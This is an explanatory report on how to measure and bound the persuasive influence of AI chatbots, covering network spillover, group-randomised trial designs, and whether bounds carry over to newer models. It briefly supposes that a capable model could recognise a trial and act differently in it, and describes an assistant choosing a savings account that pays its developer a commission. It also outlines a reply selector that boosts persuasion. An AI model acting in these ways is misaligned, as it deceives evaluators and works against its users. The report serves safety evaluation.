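The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had already clicked an "I Voted" button. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than among those who saw no message (standard error 0.17). The message without pictures had no detectable effect on turnout.

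To see whether the effect spread, Bond and colleagues compared the friends of people who had seen the message with the friends of people who had not. Each close friend who saw it raised a person's likelihood of voting by 0.224 percentage points. They counted roughly the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on the site as close, and found no detectable effect from other friends. They estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

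The estimated effect through close friends was 1.8 points per user. Because 98% of users saw the message with pictures, the control group had almost as many exposed friends as everyone else, and those friends would have raised its turnout by about the same amount. The ordinary comparison therefore measured only 0.39 points, less than a fifth of the combined effect of about 2.2 points.

The figure for friends is imprecise. If no influence had spread, chance would usually have produced an estimate between −1.3 and 1.2 points, which suggests that the true value could be from about 0.5 to 3 points. The message was also designed to be social, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is private unless the user mentions it.

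Experiments with AI have found similar links between people, mostly in small groups. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot joined ten-minute group discussions about AI in healthcare and introduced missing arguments. Across two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people, the participants themselves then raised a wider range of arguments. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025) found that people changed their attitudes more when a second AI in the conversation appeared to be persuaded, and less when it resisted persuasion. This suggests that seeing another participant persuaded can help persuade a person, although the other participant in this study was an AI.

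AI's effect on individuals can also change what happens when they meet as a group. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people reflected on an issue with an AI before discussing it. Their positions moved an average of 0.42 points on a 7-point scale before the discussion, compared with 0.24 in the control condition. People in the control condition then moved more during the discussion. The gap between the most extreme opinions in each group narrowed by 0.56 points after reflection with the AI and by 0.37 in the control condition. A trial that surveyed people only before they met would have missed this difference.

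AI may also influence whom people listen to. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, had 1,265 Americans rate political statements, see other people's ratings and choose whom to follow. Some participants also saw a message from an accurate AI bot. Their ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 points without the bot. (These figures follow the paper's text, since one of its tables has the labels the other way round.)

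Participants with the bot also appeared to follow more accurate people, by 0.46 points on a 0–4 scale, but the calculation exaggerates the difference. Proma and colleagues left the bot out of the average for participants who followed it, and left out the most accurate person for everyone else. The control group's choices would therefore look worse even if the bot had changed nothing.

Automated influence does not always spread. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to Reddit users from two accounts, one labelled as a bot and one that looked human. Across 2,442 posts and comments, the awards did not detectably increase how much recipients wrote or how much response they drew from others. But each award was just a badge with a one-line compliment, which is a much weaker influence than a conversation, so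 this result is only slight reassurance about chatbots.

### Assigning whole groups

Cluster randomization assigns whole groups, such as villages or offices, to exposure or control. Researchers estimate the average outcome in exposed groups minus the average in control groups. If everyone in the exposed groups has the chatbot, and people influence one another only within their own group, this difference includes both the chatbot's direct effect on each person and any effect that spreads from person to person.

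At least one trial of AI persuasion has used this design. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls in 180 Chinese school classes. Parents in half of the classes could use a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks to ask about the HPV vaccine. In that time, 7.1% of them had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents in the other classes.

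Each school had classes of both kinds. Hou and colleagues caution that girls may have talked to friends in other classes, which would make the chatbot look less effective than it was. In a trial meant to show that a chatbot has little influence, such conversations would make the result falsely reassuring. No published trial appears to have used group assignment to set an upper limit on unwanted influence by AI.

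### Separating the direct effect from its spread

A two-stage design also varies the share of people exposed within each group. Researchers randomly assign each group a share, such as none, half or all, and then randomly choose which members receive the chatbot. Hudgens and Halloran defined the quantities this design estimates in 2008. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains their use in vaccine research, where one person's vaccination can protect another.

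Let μ(1, s) be the average outcome of exposed people in groups where a share s is exposed, and μ(0, s) the average outcome of unexposed people in the same groups. The table continues the town example, where the average opinion is 50 when nobody has the chatbot.

| Quantity | Definition | Example (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | μ(1, ½) − μ(0, ½) | 54 − 53 = 1 |
| Indirect (spillover) effect | μ(0, ½) − μ(0, 0) | 53 − 50 = 3 |
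| Total effect on an exposed person | μ(1, ½) − μ(0, 0) | 54 − 50 = 4 |
| Overall effect on a half-exposed group | average of everyone in the group − μ(0, 0) | 53.5 − 50 = 3.5 |
| Overall effect if everyone is exposed | μ(1, 1) − μ(0, 0) | 57 − 50 = 7 |

An ordinary trial estimates only the effect in the first row. A developer who wants to reassure the public should bound the overall effect when the expected share of people use the chatbot, and also when a larger share do, in case it becomes more popular.

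Testing several shares is important because the effect may not grow steadily. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 repeatedly describe the same abstract shape in random pairs, and varied how many members were AI agents. Agreement within the group was 8% higher than in an all-human group when one member in eight was an AI, 23% lower when a third were, and slightly higher when three-quarters were. The participant numbers imply that only one group was tested at each share, so ordinary differences between groups could have produced part of this pattern.

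Two-stage trials are rare even in medicine, according to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*. One example is *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras that varied the share of households assigned to treatment across villages, then chose the households at random. An AI company could do the same with employers that buy its assistant, by randomly varying the share of each firm's staff who get access first.

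### Groups drawn from a social network

Friendships usually extend beyond a single village or office. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* notes that a two-stage design may be unworkable when people's social circles overlap. Ugander and colleagues instead divide a social network into clusters of closely connected people and randomly assign each cluster to treatment or control.

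Researchers then analyze only people who are "network exposed", meaning that enough of their friends share their assignment for them to behave as they would if everyone did. Suppose this requires all ten of a person's friends. With individual coin tosses, the chance that the person and all ten friends receive the chatbot is 1 in 2,048. If the eleven people fall into three clusters, and each cluster is assigned by a single toss, the chance is 1 in 8. They weight each person by the inverse of this probability, because people whose friends are spread across many clusters are less likely to be exposed and would otherwise be underrepresented. The estimate is unbiased if the rule for who counts as exposed is right.

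Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014) argue in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* that this rule is usually only an approximation, because friends are themselves influenced by their own friends. In their simulations, clustering greatly reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. It helped most when people influenced each other strongly and the network was tightly knit. Restricting the analysis to people whose friends shared their assignment reduced the bias further, but often made the estimate so imprecise that a simple comparison had less error overall. The less precise method may still be better for assurance, because imprecision raises the upper confidence bound, while bias from influence spreading between clusters usually lowers it.

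The size of the leak matters a great deal. If a share c of each person's friends are in the same cluster and half of the other friends are exposed, then the share of exposed friends is c + (1 − c)/2 in exposed clusters and (1 − c)/2 in control clusters. The difference is c, so the trial measures

β + γc.

In the town example, this is 1 + 6c. If half of people's friends are in their own cluster, the trial measures 4 of the true 7 points, and if 80% are, it measures 5.8. A developer can check whether influence spreads between people by assigning some users individually and others by cluster. A clearly larger effect under cluster assignment would be good evidence that it does.

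Bond and colleagues' results suggest that clusters may not need to include all of a person's acquaintances, since the effect on voting spread only through close friends, who made up about 7% of friendships. But a chatbot company, unlike Facebook, usually has no record of its users' friends, so it would have to randomize by household, workplace or town and accept that more influence would spread between clusters.

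### What group assignment costs

Members of a group resemble one another because they share teachers, employers and local news, so each additional member provides less new information than a stranger would. Let σ be the standard deviation of individual answers and ρ the correlation between the answers of two people in the same group. The sum of m members' answers has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ².

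Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which group assignment increases the variance. For groups of 100 with ρ = 0.02, it is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so 10,000 people assigned in groups provide as much information as about 3,360 assigned individually. The table shows the upper bound that 10,000 people could support if ρ were 0.02 and the estimated effect were zero.

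| Group size | Number of groups | Design effect | Effective number of people | 95% upper bound (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.18 | 8,470 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.98 | 3,360 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20.98 | 480 | 0.17 |

As a group grows, its contribution approaches that of 1/ρ independent people, which is 50 here. A bound of 0.05 standard deviations takes 6,850 individually assigned people per arm, so it would require at least 137 groups per arm, however large the groups were. Having few groups also makes it hard to estimate how much groups differ by chance, so the multiplier on the standard error has to be larger. It is 1.86 instead of 1.645 with ten groups in total, and 2.92 with four. With one group per arm, no bound is possible without outside information, because the experiment can't distinguish the chatbot's effect from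 any other difference between the two groups.

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) had participants in networks of 25 positions pass on and revise statements about whether red meat causes disease. Final polarization was 0.45 in a network of people and 0.20 in one that was half AI, but the researchers ran each of these networks only once. They ran an all-AI network 21 times, and the reported confidence interval implies that its final polarization had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If networks with people vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be chance. Gaubert and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

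Researchers also have to guess ρ when they plan a trial. Hou and colleagues assumed 0.05 and found 0.113. With about 15 parents per class, the design effect was roughly 2.6 instead of the planned 1.5, so the 2,671 parents gave about as much precision as 1,040 independent parents would have. The chatbot's effect was large enough to detect anyway, but a trial that needed a tight upper bound might have failed. Spread itself can increase ρ, because people who persuade one another become more alike, so group trials may be least precise when influence spreads most, which is also when they are most needed.

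### Effects that appear only when a whole society uses the system

Some effects reach exposed and control groups alike. If most journalists consult the same assistant, its slant may appear in newspapers that everyone reads. Politicians may change their positions when they see opinion shifting, and people may stop trusting written arguments once they suspect that an AI wrote most of them. If such changes move everyone by k points, the average in both sets of groups rises by k and the difference between them stays the same. Adding towns or improving the clusters does not reveal these effects, because all the towns belong to one society.

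A staggered release can recover part of the missing effect by treating countries as the groups. A company would launch its assistant in a randomly chosen half of the countries and compare opinions there with opinions in the other half until it launches in those too. Suppose that national averages change over six months for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the estimated effect were zero, the upper bound would be about 1.6 points with ten countries in each half and 5.8 points with two.

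The launch order has to be random, but companies usually choose it for legal or commercial reasons. A country that waits may already have similar assistants from competitors, which would hide part of the effect. News and online arguments also cross borders, especially between countries that share a language. Once the assistant is available everywhere, no comparison group is left, so the company cannot measure effects that take longer to appear than the gap between the first launch and the last.

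## Whether results carry over to more capable systems

By the time a long trial or a staggered launch ends, the company may have replaced the chatbot it tested. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' 2025 study of persuasive conversations tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.6 points (standard error 0.41, 95% upper confidence bound 9.3), and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. The two versions had the same name and were probably about the same size. A correct claim that GPT-4o moves opinions by at most 9.3 points would therefore have become false within eight months.

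Suppose a trial gives an upper bound U on one model's effect, and the next model's effect is larger by at most M. The next model's effect is then at most U + M. The trial contains no information about M, so the developer has to get it from evidence about how persuasion changes as models improve. If U has a 5% chance of being wrong and M has a 10% chance, the combined bound has up to a 15% chance of being wrong.

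### Does persuasion grow with size?

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 25,982 people that measured the persuasive effect of arguments of about 200 words, written by 24 models on ten American policy issues. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values set in training). Since ln 10 ≈ 2.3, a model ten times as large would move opinions by about 2.9 points more.

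A logarithmic curve flattens but never stops rising, so the curve alone does not imply a ceiling. The researchers expected an "imminent ceiling" because of how models scored on writing messages that were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The largest models already had perfect scores, and model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion after the researchers adjusted for the score. This is only weak evidence of a ceiling, because any competent essay can get a perfect score, so the score cannot show whether a better essay would persuade more people.

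The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), concludes more cautiously that larger models "may not" be much more persuasive. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, the best-fitting curve implies that a tenfold increase in size adds less than 1 point. The earlier curve, fitted to data from the same experiment, implies a gain about three times as large.

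In the study of conversations, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models that the researchers had given the same chat training, the increase was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had prepared for release by their own methods, it was only 0.32 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9). GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, though both are probably much larger.

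Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, seems to matter more than size. In a direct comparison across all conditions, the two GPT-4o versions differed by 3.5 points. Based on the overall trend, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

In the single-message results, none of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages, which might have suggested that AI would remain about as persuasive as people. Two years later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI beat elite debaters and professional canvassers in conversation. The persuasiveness of single messages may still have plateaued, since a message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points and one from the larger GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. But the plateau did not carry over to conversations, as the researchers had warned it might not. By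 2025, they were predicting that AI could surpass elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. That forecast, based on why the models were persuasive, was better than one based on the trend in their size.

### Predicting the next model

A developer could try to estimate M by fitting a line to past models. The ten open models with identical chat training suit this best, because differences in post-training cannot distort the trend. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute, in units of 10²¹ arithmetic operations. An ordinary least-squares line through the ten effects that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report is

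effect = 5.18 + 2.20 × (x − 2.60).

(The slope is steeper than their 1.83 because they also used data from a second experiment and gave more weight to precise estimates.)

A 95% prediction interval shows where the result for one new model should fall if it follows the same pattern:

predicted effect ± 2.31 × 0.82 × √(1 + 1/10 + (x − 2.60)²/10.99).

Here 0.82 is the typical distance of a model from the line, and 2.31 is the multiplier for a line fitted to ten points. The last term widens the interval as x moves away from the models already tested. For a model with ten times the compute of the largest one, x is 5.56 and the predicted effect is 11.7 points, with an interval from 9.1 to 14.3.

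The same line can be checked against four company models that were not used to fit it.

| Model | Predicted effect (points) | 95% prediction interval | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 9.5 | 7.3–11.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.5 | 7.3–11.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.2 | 8.6–13.7 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 11.9 | 9.3–14.6 | 9.1 |

One result falls just below its interval and another is at the very top of its interval, which is poor for intervals meant to contain 95% of results. The line predicts the same result for both versions of GPT-4o because it uses only compute.

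Suppose the developer of the next model also adopts a post-training method that adds 3.5 points, the same as the difference between those two versions. The prediction rises from 11.7 to 15.2 points, above the top of the original interval, and the new interval runs from 12.6 to 17.8. If the developer had promised to stay below 15 points, the original forecast would have wrongly suggested that the model would meet that limit. Testing more models trained without the new method would narrow the interval but would not make it more likely to include the result for a model trained with it.

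The prediction also depends on the choice of curve. A slightly bent curve fits the ten models about as well as the straight line and predicts 9.7 points for the next one, with an interval from 5.6 to 13.8. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tried a flexible curve and found that it did not predict significantly better than a line. With so few models, the data cannot show whether persuasion is levelling off.

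### More persuasion from the same model

A bound can also fail without any change to the model if someone finds a better way to use it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second AI model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone who can download a model can add such a selector.

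Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable benefit. The selector helped company models much less, adding 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a small model more persuasive, but the targets were other AI models, and the small model was still less persuasive than the leading models.

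Even instructions that work well on one system may not work well on another. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compares plain instructions to persuade with instructions to use facts and evidence, which had worked best in the earlier conversation study. The table gives results from the second of two experiments, as the percentage-point increase in the share of people taking the chatbot's side.

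| Model | Plain instructions | Instructions to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 had the largest effect of the four models with plain instructions and the smallest with the other set. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, but GPT-4.1's effect dropped similarly in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7. A developer who reused the best instructions from an earlier study could therefore seriously underestimate a new model's effect.

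Models of similar age had quite different effects in the same experiments. On the minimum wage, with both sets of instructions combined, the effect was 16.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.5 for GPT-5, 13.6 for Gemini 3 and 10.7 for Grok 4, each with a standard error of 1.4. A bound for one company's model is therefore poor evidence about another's. The researchers conclude that recent gains in general capability have made AI considerably more persuasive. That is plausible, but the companies also changed their post-training, and the experiments cannot separate the two causes.

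### New features and a changing public

A new feature, such as memory, can make a model influence people in ways that the trial did not measure. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that giving the AI personal information, including a participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.43 points to its effect. This is some reassurance about simple personalisation, but an assistant with a year of stored conversations has far more information about its user, who may also have come to trust it.

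Results from text conversations may not carry over to systems that speak. *The sound of persuasion* reports an experiment in which 4,300 people had phone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their political views. The experiment randomized whether the voice sounded male or female, so it can't measure the difference between speech and text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research that found video only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, but it is unclear whether the same is true of two-way conversations.

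An assistant that acts autonomously for its user can change an outcome without persuading anyone. If a user asks it to choose a savings account and it picks one that pays the developer a commission, it has affected where the user's money goes without changing their beliefs. A trial that measured only people's opinions would find no effect.

Results may also stop holding because people change. The political scientist Kevin Munger uses the term "temporal validity" for whether a finding still holds later, and argues that research on digital media goes out of date especially quickly. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people who know how AI models work seem to be less easily persuaded by them. If that knowledge spreads, the bounds from earlier experiments may become too high. They may become too low if people instead get used to following an assistant's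 advice because it is usually right. Both could happen at once in different groups of users.

A more capable model may also be better at recognising a trial and behaving differently in it, in which case the bound would not apply to ordinary use.

### Trials lag behind releases

The newest models in the large academic and government trials are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues finished collecting conversations in May 2026. By December, the strongest public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so those trials give no direct bound for any of the three.

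The delay is hard to avoid. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* included a second experiment in November 2025 because new models had come out shortly after the first began in August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 later in November, which was too late to include it. Researchers can also lose access to a model before an experiment begins. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4.5, as originally planned, because GPT-4.5 was no longer available to outside developers when the experiment began.

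### Perhaps the limits are in people

If people's attention and willingness to change their minds limit persuasion, a more capable model may be only slightly more persuasive, and bounds measured on older models could hold for years. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues note that influential theories of communication predict hard psychological limits on persuasion. They also doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot.

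Reading time is probably a constraint, since a faster model could not make people read much more in the same time. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply over about 6.5 turns, or roughly 1,900 words per conversation. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, reading them takes about eight minutes of a conversation that usually lasted 14.

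The gains from adding information also seem to shrink. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. If persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, doubling the number would add

4.2 × ln 2/ln(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points.

Going from 37 claims to 74 would therefore help only modestly, even if people read them all. This estimate is rough because the limited AI also replied more slowly.

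There is historical reason to doubt that results carry over to more capable systems, because people's resistance to one form of influence may be a poor guide to their resistance to the next. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choices at less than one percentage point. Anyone who had taken that as the limit of how far people can be persuaded would have greatly underestimated the effect of conversations with AI.

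Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the different groups of human persuaders. Better arguments might have persuaded the other 52%, or these people may be impossible to persuade in one conversation.

Low exposure is an even less reliable protection, because companies can change how often a chatbot raises a subject. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, told Science News that a chatbot could bring up a politician while answering a question about dinner. If a redesigned chatbot raised the subject with ten times as many users, the average effect would be about ten times as large, even if the model were no more persuasive.

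The case for human limits is therefore fairly good for the average effect of one text conversation on political opinions. A developer who tests that outcome with strong instructions could reasonably expect the next model to gain a few points rather than 20. The case is much weaker for actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that conditions in which people felt they had learned more changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87) but did not produce more petition signatures (−0.15). So a limit on how much people can read may not limit what an AI can get them to do.

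### Expiry dates, retests and margins

The simplest remedy is to give every bound an expiry date. If persuasion may grow by g points a month, a bound U stays below a limit L for (L − U)/g months. The difference of 3.5 points between the two versions of GPT-4o over 7.7 months suggests a g of about 0.45. With a bound of 13 points and a limit of 15 for an instructed persuader, the result would expire after

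(15 − 13)/0.45 ≈ 4.4 months.

At that rate, persuasion could grow by 2.7 points between tests if a developer reassesses every six months, as in METR's example framework. One pair of versions is weak evidence for setting such a schedule, so a developer should update g as more models go through trials.

An expiry date can't protect against a sudden jump in capability, so some changes should void the bound immediately. These include new post-training, different standing instructions, and the addition of memory, voice or the power to act for users. Changes made by outsiders, such as a better reply selector for a downloadable model, should also count.

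A cheap automated test could help a developer decide when a smaller change needs a trial. Across 13 conditions in the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasion. A developer could count the claims each new version makes and run a trial if the number rises sharply. The developer should still run any scheduled trial when the count is low, because *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that the use of named sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes of opinion. The count also would not detect a growing effect on people's actions.

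Each retest should include the previously tested model as well as the new one. Comparing the old model's results across the two trials shows how the public has changed, and comparing the two models within the new trial shows how the technology has changed. In the benchmarking study, Grok 4 happened to be included in both experiments. On the minimum wage, its effect was 12.7 points in the first and 10.7 in the second. The effect of Google's model fell only from 14.1 to 13.6 points, so its lead over Grok 4 grew from 1.4 to 2.9. The margin of error is several points, and only the second experiment had chatbots argue on both sides, so this example illustrates the method but is not strong evidence of a gain.

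An experiment would need about 10,700 people per model to show that a new model moves people's opinions at most 1 point further than the old one, assuming the two are equally persuasive and answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Asking people for their opinions beforehand could reduce this to about 5,900. Companies would also have to keep old models available to researchers after withdrawing them from sale.

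Developers can prepare for improvements by testing a version that is more persuasive than the one they plan to release. They could train it to persuade, add a reply selector and try many sets of instructions. If this version stays below the limit, the released model has a margin of safety, and so do later models that are no more persuasive than the strengthened version. The developer has to check that the extra training worked, because a strengthened model could still be less persuasive than the next product. The selector added only 0.63 points to company models on average, far less than the 3.5-point difference between two ordinary releases of GPT-4o.

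Building such a model is risky because someone could steal it or copy the method. The AI Security Institute does not let researchers share most transcripts from its persuasion experiments, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models. A developer could keep the strengthened version on secure computers and delete it after the trial, but deleting it would leave nothing to compare with the next release. A better option would be to store it securely and let an outside evaluator run the comparison.
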